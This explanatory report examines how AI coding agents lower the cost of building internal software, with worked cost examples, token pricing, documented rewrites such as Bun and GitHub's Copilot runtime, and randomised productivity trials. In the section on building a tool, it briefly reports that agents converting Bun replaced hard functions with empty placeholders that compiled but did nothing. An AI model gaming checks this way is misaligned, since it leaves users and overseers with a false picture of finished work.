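# AI coding tools, the cost of internal software, and the demand for software engineers

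## What is internal software, and why did so much of it go unbuilt?

Internal software is software that an organisation makes for its own staff and does not sell. Since about 2025, coding agents (AI systems that plan, write, run and repair programs) have been able to produce most of the code for a small internal tool from a description in plain language. The cost of making such tools has dropped sharply. People disagree about whether firms will stop paying for software they could make themselves, and whether cheaper software means more or less work for software engineers.

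Internal software is mostly unglamorous. Examples include a form that routes a purchase request to the right manager, a dashboard that gathers yesterday's sales from forty shops onto one page, and a script that checks supplier invoices against delivery notes. Case Western Reserve University's *The New Default* describes a scheduling tool that the university's management school built for itself. For years the school had worked out by hand who would teach which course, in which room and at what time, because no product on the market could handle its constraints. The tool now does a job that used to take weeks of administrative work.

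Internal software has to suit one organisation rather than many buyers with different needs, and any return on it comes from hours saved and mistakes avoided rather than from sales. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* sorts software into three types: prepackaged programs, which vendors sell or license in standard form; custom programs, which an outside developer tailors to one client's specification; and own-account programs, which an organisation creates for its own use. Internal software includes most custom and own-account programs.

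American firms invested $97.4 billion in own-account software in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). The Bureau puts investment in custom software at $261.0 billion, and its *Private fixed investment* (2025) puts the total for all software at $693.0 billion. Own-account software therefore made up about 14% of the total and custom software about 38%. Because these shares are measured in dollars, a handful of very large systems can outweigh thousands of small tools. The figures also exclude maintenance, which the Bureau does not count as investment.

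### Who made it before AI

Employees wrote some internal software, and contractors wrote a great deal of it. *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study (Crane and Soto, 2026), reports that about 40% of US coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry that consists largely of contract work. The study's breakdown for 2022 gives 33%, but on either figure the industry employs far more coders than any other listed.

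The rest came from people whose job was something else. Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011) say in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* that most programs are written by people who are not professional developers. They cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas and queries. A spreadsheet formula is a small program because it takes inputs from some cells and computes an output in another. Burnett and Scaffidi, in *End-User Development*, treat the spreadsheet, starting with VisiCalc around 1980, as the first major tool that let ordinary staff program for themselves. Later, low-code tools let staff assemble an application from ready-made forms and blocks, with little or no typed code.

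This route had limits. A teacher who keeps marks in a spreadsheet can live with its quirks because she knows them. Ko and colleagues point out that once her colleagues start using the same file, it has to work for uses she never planned for, and design and testing begin to matter. They give the example of a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one spreadsheet formula.

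### What a tool costs

Take the approvals form again. Its cost has roughly four parts.

- **Deciding what is wanted.** Who may approve what, up to which amount? What happens when the approver is on holiday? Traditionally an analyst wrote the answers into a specification, the people affected reviewed it, and someone more senior chose a design.
- **Writing and debugging the code.** A developer builds the form, the rules and the database behind it, then hunts down whatever does not work.
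- **Testing and release.** Someone tries the awkward cases, connects the form to the company's login and accounting systems, and puts it where staff can reach it.
- **Upkeep.** Managers leave, spending limits change, a connected system changes its format, and somebody finds a security hole.

The first three parts together make up the cost of the build. The cost of ownership is that plus the cost of running, securing and changing the tool over its life. Upkeep is commonly believed to be the larger share, with the benchmarking group ISBSG citing a range of 65 to 85 percent.

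It is surprisingly uncertain how the effort of building software divides between coding and other phases. The Shape of Code's *Huge effort data-set for project phases* (2017) drew attention to a paper by Yong Wang and Jing Zhang whose data on effort by project phase was about ten times as large as all the public data combined. Until then, any standard percentage quoted for coding was based on very little data. The split matters because a tool that only speeds up coding can save no more than coding's share of the cost.

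### Why so many useful tools went unbuilt

Most of the build cost is fixed. Writing the approvals form takes about as much work for twenty users as for two thousand. And the fixed cost was high: five years ago, according to Case Western Reserve University, a custom internal application meant several months with an outside developer and a six-figure budget. (The account promotes a university lab that builds such tools, so it has some interest in making the old way look bad.)

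Some made-up but plausible numbers show what this did to small tools. Suppose a build costs $100,000 and upkeep $10,000 a year. Twenty employees each save a quarter of an hour a week, or 250 hours in a fifty-week year, and an hour of their time costs the firm $60. The tool then saves $15,000 a year. After upkeep, $5,000 is left, and the firm waits twenty years to get its money back. In general, with *n* users, a yearly saving of *v* per user, yearly upkeep *m* and build cost *F*, the wait is

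*F* / (*nv* − *m*) years.

A company with two thousand such employees would recover the same $100,000 in under a month, which is why large firms built things that small firms did without. If the build cost fell to $5,000, the small firm would recover it in one year. But if the tool costs $15,000 a year to maintain, the small firm gains nothing even when the build is free.

Time was an obstacle as well as money. Burnett and Scaffidi note that information systems departments rarely had the staff time to build everything users asked for, and that professional development was too slow for needs that could change from month to month or even day to day. Cutter Consortium's *Application Development Backlogs* (1999) reported a survey in which over 30% of companies had a backlog of 13 to 24 months. An approvals form for twenty people would have waited in the same queue as billing and payroll. The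 backlog figure probably understates the shortage, since staff who expect a two-year wait tend not to ask for software.

Firms usually bought an existing product instead. Managers call the choice between making a tool in-house and paying a vendor for one "build or buy". Economists have an older and more general version, "make or buy", which compares the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of getting it from a supplier. For software, the comparison long favoured buying. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains, a vendor can spread its development costs over many customers, while a firm that builds for itself must cover them alone. If a program costs $1 million to write and a thousand firms buy it, each needs to pay only $1,000 towards that cost.

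Price statistics partly support this account. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that from around 1960 to 1998, prices of prepackaged software fell by about 10% a year, while the price of software that businesses wrote for themselves rose by about 4% a year. The agency attributes the fall to economies of scale. The rise is weaker evidence because the agency derived it from pay and other input costs, and assumed that in-house programmers became almost no more efficient, since each program tends to be a "one-shot effort". Spending also shifted toward prepackaged software. The in-house share of US software investment, including government investment, fell from nearly half in the 1970s to 34% in 1998, while the prepackaged share rose from about 8% to 26%.

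Today the standard product is usually software as a service (SaaS), which a customer rents from a vendor over the internet, generally for a monthly or yearly fee per user. Besides the code, the fee can cover updates, support and ready-made connections to the customer's other systems. Open-source programs, which anyone may use and modify, have been around for decades, but free code alone was not enough because, as *The Customer Is the Builder* notes, someone still has to choose a program, adapt it, verify it and keep it working.

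By the time coding agents arrived, the rule of thumb was, in the words of Case Western Reserve University, "Buy what you can; build only when you must." The rule was sensible, but it had a downside that didn't appear on any bill. Vendors design for the typical customer, so a firm with an unusual process either changed the process to suit the product or kept a spreadsheet alongside it.

### From code completion to coding agents

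The idea of generating a program from plain language is older than the current tools. Burnett and Scaffidi describe a 2005 system that turned English descriptions into Python code. They note that such systems handled only a narrow range of requests and that users could not easily predict the results. The current tools began with code completion. GitHub Copilot, which Bhati (2026) dates to 2021 in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, suggested the next few lines in the developer's editor, and the developer accepted or rejected them. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers could also describe a problem in a chat window and paste the answer into their program. Completion and chat tools are both called coding assistants, because a person still writes the program. A coding agent works through the whole task, editing files, running commands and tests, and trying again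 until the task is done. The start-up Cognition demonstrated an early commercial agent, Devin, in March 2024. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) dates the preview of Anthropic's Claude Code to February 2025, its general release to that May, and the general release of OpenAI's Codex agent to June. An agent often delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that the team merges once someone accepts it. AI companies bill for their models by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, so the cost of building software now includes tokens as well as wages.

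Most professional developers now use agents, though surveys differ on how often. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used them at work at least weekly in May to July 2026 and 68% used them daily, based on a survey of more than 15,000 people. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% used them daily in April, up from 14% in 2025. Differences in the questions and respondents explain part of the gap. JetBrains, which sells coding tools, asked professional developers about coding agents and weighted its sample to match the world's developers. Stack Overflow asked about AI agents for any kind of work, and its respondents included students and academic researchers, who use them less. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey are volunteers, recruited mainly through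 the company's own site and mailing list.

How developers use the tools is better evidence of what a build costs. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among developers who use AI in development, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. So far, then, developers use AI most for writing and debugging code, the second of the four parts of a tool's cost, and much less for release and upkeep.

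### Build cost, productivity and demand

People often conflate three quantities when they argue about AI and programming jobs. The cost of a build is what an organisation spends to get one working tool. A developer's productivity is how much they produce in a given time. Researchers often approximate it by counting finished tasks or merged pull requests, though neither is quite the same as useful software. The demand for developers is how much of their work employers want to pay for at a given wage.

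A change in developers' productivity need not show up in the cost of software or the number of jobs. A developer may write code twice as fast while an approvals form costs nearly as much as before, because the finance department still needs six weeks to agree on the spending limits. Productivity alone doesn't determine the number of jobs either. Imagine a firm with ten developers who all become twice as productive. If the firm wants the same amount of software as before, it needs only five developers. If it wants twice as much, it needs all ten, and if it wants three times as much, it needs fifteen. Crane and Soto make the same point about coders in general, and conclude that whether the number of jobs rises or falls is an empirical question.

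Build costs can fall sharply without any developer becoming more productive. Suppose a hospital ward manager uses an agent to make a rota tool over a weekend. A developer has lost some work if the hospital would otherwise have hired a contractor. But for most of the history of small tools, it was more likely that the tool would never have been built. In that case no developer has lost work, and one may gain some when three other wards want to use the tool and somebody has to make it secure.

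## How does a coding agent build a small tool, and what does the build cost?

This section returns to the example of the approvals form, now as a purchase-approval tool for an office of 30 people. Staff currently email their requests, managers answer when they have time, and the finance team records the answers in a spreadsheet. One developer will build the tool with a coding agent.

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness. The model only produces text. When the text contains a command, to open a file or run the tests, for example, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. A better harness can make the same model much more useful. Bhati notes that in October 2023 no system could fix more than about 2% of the problems in a benchmark of real problems from open-source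 projects. Researchers at Princeton reached 12.5% in 2024, largely by giving the model better commands for finding, editing and testing code. By April 2026 the best agents fixed about 78% of the problems in a filtered version of the benchmark.

### From description to release

The developer starts by describing the tool. The prompt "Build a purchase-approval tool" would produce a working program, but the agent would have to guess rules such as who approves a $3,000 laptop and whether a manager can approve her own request. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), a case study at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, includes the template that the bank's engineer filled in for each job. It has space for a single clear statement of the task, what is out of scope, which files the agent should expect to change, the tests the result must pass, and actions the agent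 must not take. Vague descriptions led to unusable code whichever AI tool the engineer used. An agent can draft the description, but someone in the office still has to know the approval rules.

Next the agent lists the existing folders and opens the files that seem relevant, such as the code for the company login and the layout of the staff database. The developer has to supply any relevant facts that the files leave out. For example, if the payroll system overwrites the staff table every Sunday night and the agent stores each manager's spending limit there, the tool will work all week and then lose the limits on Sunday. At Itaú, undocumented behaviour in older systems was the most common reason that a description fell short, and the resulting rework cost more than a fuller description would have.

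The agent then proposes a plan: a table for requests, a form, a page for approvers, a reminder email and some tests. The developer reads and corrects it. On large jobs, this stage is worth spending time on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to convert Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the conversion with the model before it wrote any code, and then tried the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files.

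Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent edits the files and runs the program. Say the first run stops with an error because the database has no column called "approver". The agent reads the message, opens the database definition, finds that the column is called "manager_id", corrects its code and runs the program again. It handles each failing test the same way. Meanwhile, the developer decides whether to allow risky commands and interrupts if the agent goes off course. Some jobs need a lot of steering. Willison (2026) quotes a developer on the Ladybird web browser who converted about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, using hundreds of small prompts. The developer thought the work would have taken him several months by hand.

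Runs can fail at this stage even when every check passes. When Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile (translate into a runnable program without errors), agents replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He changed the instructions, and the problem went away within a few hours. A gap in the description is harder to spot. If the description doesn't mention holidays, the agent may not write a rule for absent managers or a test for one, and all the tests will still pass.

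When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request and a person reviews it. For the approval tool, the developer should at least read the rules on who may approve what, and then try to break them. Reviewers still reject many agents' changes. Microsoft began using GitHub's Copilot agent in May 2025 on the code behind .NET, its platform for building and running programs, and 67.9% of the agent's pull requests succeeded, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft staff and 79.7% for outside contributors. A human maintainer had requested all the agent's changes, so unwanted submissions don't explain the gap. But .NET is far harder to work on than an office form, and models have improved since the experiment began.

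Other agents can do some of the reviewing. In the Bun conversion, Sumner had at least two other agents check each piece of work. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and he told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught memory errors in code that looked plausible and compiled cleanly.

Finally, the developer connects the tool to the company's login, puts it on a server and gives 30 people access. This can mean waiting for other people. At Itaú, the engineer's output per hour, measured by the bank's own complexity score, rose more than fivefold between the first three-week period and the third, partly because the mix of work changed. But a piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to get through the whole process, because other people had to test and approve it.

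### The cost of one build

The cost of a build with an agent is the cost of people's time plus the cost of tokens:

*B* = *w*(*c* + *o*) + *pT*

Here *w* is the cost of an hour of work, *c* the hours spent on coding, *o* the hours spent on everything else, *T* the number of tokens and *p* the price per token. In practice *pT* is a sum of three products, because AI companies charge different prices for input (text the model is sent), output (text it produces) and cached input (text it was sent recently and is sent again).

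Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The input and output prices are four times the median for comparable models, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts at $2 and $10. Prices also change quickly. Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic's previous version cost $10 and $50 until 9 November 2026. Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* reports that the cut made the new model 20% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

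The following figures for the approval tool are illustrative. They assume a much simpler job than building the six-figure custom applications that Case Western Reserve University described.

| | Before agents | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Other work | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost of time at $100 an hour | $12,000 | $2,500 |
| Tokens | none | $60 |
| **Cost of the build** | **$12,000** | **$2,560** |

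At Fable 5.2's prices, $60 would buy 2 million tokens of new input ($16), 80 million tokens read from the cache ($16) and 700,000 tokens of output ($28). The 20 hours of other work are for settling the rules with finance, trying out the tool, connecting it and getting permission to release it.

Coding is 20 times faster in this example, but the build is only 4.7 times cheaper. Even if coding took no time and tokens were free, the build would still cost $2,000. Work other than coding was a sixth of the original cost and is more than three quarters of the new cost.

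The result depends heavily on how many of the 120 hours originally went to coding, and there is little data on that. If coding had taken 60 hours, the same twentyfold speed-up would leave 63 hours of work and a bill of $6,360. The saving would be 47% instead of 79%.

The $60 token estimate matters less, though it could easily be too low. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per task running Fable 5.2 at its highest setting on a set of difficult tests, and at that rate $60 would cover only two tasks. But if the office needed ten times as many tokens, the build would still cost only $3,100. An extra six hours of the developer's time would add more to the cost than the extra tokens would. The example leaves out upkeep, and a subscription to an existing product might still be cheaper.

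### Three documented builds

Few real projects have published costs, and most of those are much bigger than an approval tool. Two of the best documented are conversions of existing programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors: Sumner's conversion of Bun and GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents the GitHub project as unaffordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) highlight its costs. The bank's project is closest to the work of an ordinary company, but it wasn't an internal tool either, because the engineer built a digital signature service for people without an account at the bank.

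| | Itaú signature service | GitHub's Copilot software | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 features | over 800,000 lines of new code | 535,496 lines of old code |
| Time | 9 weeks | about 14.5 weeks | 11 days |
| People | 1 engineer | 1 lead engineer, for about 3 weeks of his time, plus teammates | 1 engineer |
| AI bill | R$5,000–7,000 | about $120,000 | about $165,000 |
| Estimate without agents | 4 people for 18 weeks | a team for 1–2 years | 3 engineers for about a year |

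Interested parties supplied all of these figures. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models. GitHub sells Copilot and used it to rebuild Copilot. Three of the Itaú study's five authors work for the bank, and no outsider audited the study's numbers. The bottom row is the weakest part of the table because nobody did any of these jobs twice.

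Itaú had budgeted R$492,000 (Brazilian reais) for the project and spent R$60,000 on staff, a saving of 88%, or a little over 86% once AI tools are included. Almost all of the saving comes from using one person for nine weeks instead of four people for 18, an eighth of the staff time, so the estimate is only as reliable as the 18-week plan. The team's past pace allows a partial check. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that the four-person team had historically finished four or five features in 12 weeks. At that pace, the project's five features would have taken 12 to 15 weeks, and the saving in staff time would be 81% to 85%, which is still very large. However, the engineer had more than eight years' experience, including four with the bank's systems, and the researchers think the arrangement depended on that knowledge. They recommend pairs of engineers in future, since one person's departure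 could stall a project.

The two conversions differ from the approval tool more than their headlines suggest. In a rewrite, the old program shows most of what the new one should do, which is why Engineer's Codex describes rewrites as especially suitable for agents. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks, and the suite worked with the new code because it was written in a third language. An office that has never had an approval tool has no old program to copy and no existing tests to run.

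OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who directed the company's Codex agent for five months to build software from scratch. The project produced about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. OpenAI sells Codex, and lines of code are a poor measure of the software's usefulness, but the case shows that agents can do more than translate existing code.

At this scale, people no longer read all the code. GitHub's project had 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), averaging more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines, and that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software, although GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Sumner read a lot of Bun's new code himself but relied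 mainly on tests and reviewing agents. Bun's conversion introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One occurred because a line that looked nearly the same in both languages was left out of the finished program in the new language.

Tokens also make up a larger share of the cost in larger projects. They account for about 2% of the cost of the approval tool and 8% to 10% of the cost of the bank's project. At $100 an hour, three weeks of the lead engineer's time on the GitHub project would cost $12,000, a tenth of the AI bill (his teammates' time would narrow the gap). Token costs rise in proportion to the number of agents, but a person can set 64 agents to work, as Sumner did at the peak, with much less than 64 times the effort of supervising one.

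Bun spent $165,000 on tokens, while three engineers working for a year at $100 an hour would have cost about $600,000. The whole difference should not be counted as money saved, because Sumner says that Bun would never have spent the $600,000. Realistically, it would have kept the old code and gone on fixing its bugs one at a time. The project would otherwise not have happened, much like the small tools that firms used to leave unbuilt.

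### How much human work is in an agent's output?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tried to estimate this for developers who use agents heavily. It looked at the public code of OpenAI's Codex and asked how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI.

The data covered 7,524 pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models each read a pull request's title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, the developer's notes and a sample of the changed code. They then separately estimated how many hours one engineer who already knew the program would need to make the same change by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided those hours evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change, and totaled each person's hours for each day. The results below are for 41 core contributors.

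| Quarter | Days of work in the data | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On a day worth 24 hours or more, somebody produced at least as much as an engineer could have by hand in 24 hours without sleep. Epoch AI's headline comparison is that the share of such days rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% is only two days out of 101, so the rise from the third quarter of 2025, when there were three such days out of 422, is better evidence. By spring 2026 there were about 69. Even then, three quarters of the days in the data were worth less than 12 hours.

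The hour estimates are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models largely agreed on which changes were bigger. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that a similar method came within a factor of two or three of human estimates. But METR's models were given full records of the agents' work, while Epoch AI's were given only the finished changes, so METR's finding may not apply to Epoch AI's estimates. If the models' estimates are consistently too high or too low, that would distort the number of hours more than the trend.

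More seriously, the estimates measure the work needed to reproduce the code, not the time that AI saved. If an agent wrote 900 lines and a long set of tests for a feature that an engineer would have written by hand in 200 lines, the estimates would include the hours for all 900. Bhati thinks agents tend to write more code than necessary because it takes them so little effort. As agents write a larger share of a program, this could inflate the growth in the estimates as well as their size. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved.

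### How token bills grow

An approval tool that an agent builds for $60 is cheap. But a developer who spends $60 on an agent every working day spends about $15,000 a year, and a company with a thousand such developers spends $15 million. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) warn in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that a large organisation's token spending can reach millions of dollars a year.

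Most of the tokens go on reading. The model has no memory of its own between one command and the next, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again every time. Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, notes that the bill therefore grows with the square of the length of a session. If each turn adds *k* tokens to the conversation, then after *n* turns the model has read

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

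With 2,000 new tokens per turn, ten turns require 110,000 tokens of reading and a hundred turns require 10.1 million, about 92 times as much.

Caching removes most of this cost. At Fable 5.2's full input price, those 10.1 million tokens would cost $81. If only the new text is charged at full price and the rest is read from the cache, they cost less than $4, before output and the fee for storing text in the cache. Anthropic sells storage for either five minutes or an hour, so a developer who takes a longer break may then pay full price for the whole conversation.

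The Bun conversion used 78.6 billion tokens, of which 92% came from the cache and less than 1% were output. At Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, a little over half the cost Sumner reported a few months earlier. Output would still account for nearly a third of the bill, because each output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one.

For the same reason, some alarming figures for token use are hard to interpret. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report in *Fortune* that employees at Meta used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens with no discount for cached text. With Bun's mix of tokens and Fable 5.2's prices, the cost would be nearer $320,000, which is still a lot for one employee. This is a guess, since Meta's mix and contract prices may be quite different.

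Users on flat monthly plans did not always see these costs, but that is changing. GitHub began charging for Copilot by usage on 1 June 2026 and attributed the change to the computing demands of agents. TechTarget reported that some developers thought about leaving Copilot after working out their new bills.

Four changes to GitHub's harness each cut costs by between 2.3% and 5.5%, according to *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, which also warns that shortening the text an agent reads can raise the total cost. Switching to a cheaper model can save much more. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus model and four times the median reported by Artificial Analysis. The cheaper model may do just as well on a simple form, but if it needs an extra hour of the developer's help, the office loses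 more than the $60 it was trying to save.

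## How much faster do developers work in controlled experiments, and how well do they judge it?

Developers who use AI heavily might produce more than their colleagues even without it. They may be more skilled, keener on new tools or working on easier projects, and comparing users with non-users mixes these differences with the effect of AI. A randomised experiment avoids this by choosing at random who may use the tool, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything except access to AI, so any difference in their results is due to AI, apart from a margin of error that researchers can calculate.

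Random assignment does not make the tasks in an experiment typical, though, and the result applies only to the tools available at the time. Choosing what to measure is also hard. Timing everyone on the same exercise is precise, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Counting finished work in ordinary jobs is more realistic. However, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI can raise such counts without making anyone more productive, because developers may write longer code that does the same thing or split one job into several pull requests.

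### Early trials of Copilot

The best-known figure comes from an experiment in May and June 2022, when GitHub Copilot only completed code. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server only had to turn a text request into a text response and pass twelve tests, which the programmers could see. Pay ranged from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within half an hour. The 35 who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161.

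That is 55.8% less time. People usually quote it as "55.8% faster", which understates the speedup, since a programmer who needs 71 minutes can write nearly 2.3 servers in the time one took without Copilot. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, found this to be the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covered, although it came from a single short exercise. The exercise also suited Copilot unusually well, because models train on a lot of similar code.

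Google's engineers gained less on a harder task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of them a complex assignment like one they might get at work. AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, again with a wide confidence interval.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than exercises. They analysed experiments run at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer between September 2022 and December 2023. Each firm gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot some weeks or months before the others. The researchers then compared how many pull requests the developers completed.

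| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics firm | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 | 4,867 |
| Extra pull requests among Copilot users | 27% | 18% | 54% | 26% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 13 | 19 | 43 | 10 |

The standard error shows how far chance alone tends to move an estimate. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the combined effect runs from about 6% to 46%. Neither Accenture's result nor the electronics firm's is clear by itself. If developers spend the same hours on their tasks as before, 26% more output means about 21% less time per task (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79), which happens to match Google's figure.

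The 26% applies to developers who used Copilot, but many who had access did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Developers who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared everyone who was randomly offered Copilot with everyone who was not, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on users. Over the first 29 weeks, Microsoft developers with an offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. The offer raised the share using Copilot by an average of about 18 percentage points. Assuming it had no effect on people who ignored it, the effect on users was 3.9 ÷ 0.18, or about 22%. The 27% in the table comes from a version of this calculation that gives more weight to the weeks when Copilot use differed most between the groups.

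Scaling up also magnifies the noise, which is partly why such large experiments gave imprecise estimates. Another Accenture experiment was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. When Cui and colleagues included it, using conservative assumptions about who had used Copilot, the combined estimate dropped to 21%. They also looked for signs of worse code. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of changes from Copilot users, but at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

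Less experienced developers seem to have gained more. Microsoft staff who had joined more recently completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% for longer-serving colleagues. The newer staff were also more likely to adopt it. This difference in gains is not statistically significant, and neither is the similar one between junior and senior staff. Peng and colleagues saw the same tendency among their freelancers, but it also fell just short of significance. The pattern is plausible and recurs often enough to take seriously, but these experiments do not establish it.

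### A trial in which AI slowed people down

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced developers doing real work on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each job. Because each job was defined before this decision, developers could not make themselves look faster by splitting it up or padding the code afterwards.

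When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could ignore AI if they thought it would not help. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although nearly everyone had expected AI to make them faster.

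| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| **Measured** | **+19%** |

The developers misjudged how AI affected their speed even though they had just done the work. For every 100 minutes that a task took without AI, it took 119 minutes with AI, but they believed it had taken about 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But a developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken her without it. Some participants also found the work less tiring with AI and could easily have mistaken that for speed, although METR's evidence on this is unclear.

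Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, and some complained that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. These breakdowns rest on small groups of tasks, so they only suggest possible causes of the slowdown.

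Neither inexperience with Cursor nor cheating explains the slowdown. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and METR found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. The size of the slowdown is less certain. On average, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder. The 19% figure adjusts for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts.

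In the same trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI for each hour a task was forecast to take. A study that measured productivity in lines of code could therefore have reported a large gain on these tasks, even though AI slowed the developers down.

Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with a large speed-up on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The approval tool in the earlier example would be a small new project, without a million lines of existing code or developers who had spent five years learning it. The results therefore don't imply that the office should build it by hand.

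The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot experiment erred in the other direction, guessing that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the two trials and suggests that AI can beat expectations on small, well-defined tasks but disappoint in large programs that require a lot of background knowledge. That may be right, but the Copilot guess is weak evidence for it, because the control group, which had only watched a one-minute video of Copilot, also guessed 35%. The freelancers who used Copilot may have mostly been repeating their prior expectations.

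### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Time per task fell by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new recruits. The intervals, which both include no effect, run from a 38% fall to a 9% rise for the returning developers and from a 15% fall to a 9% rise for the new recruits.

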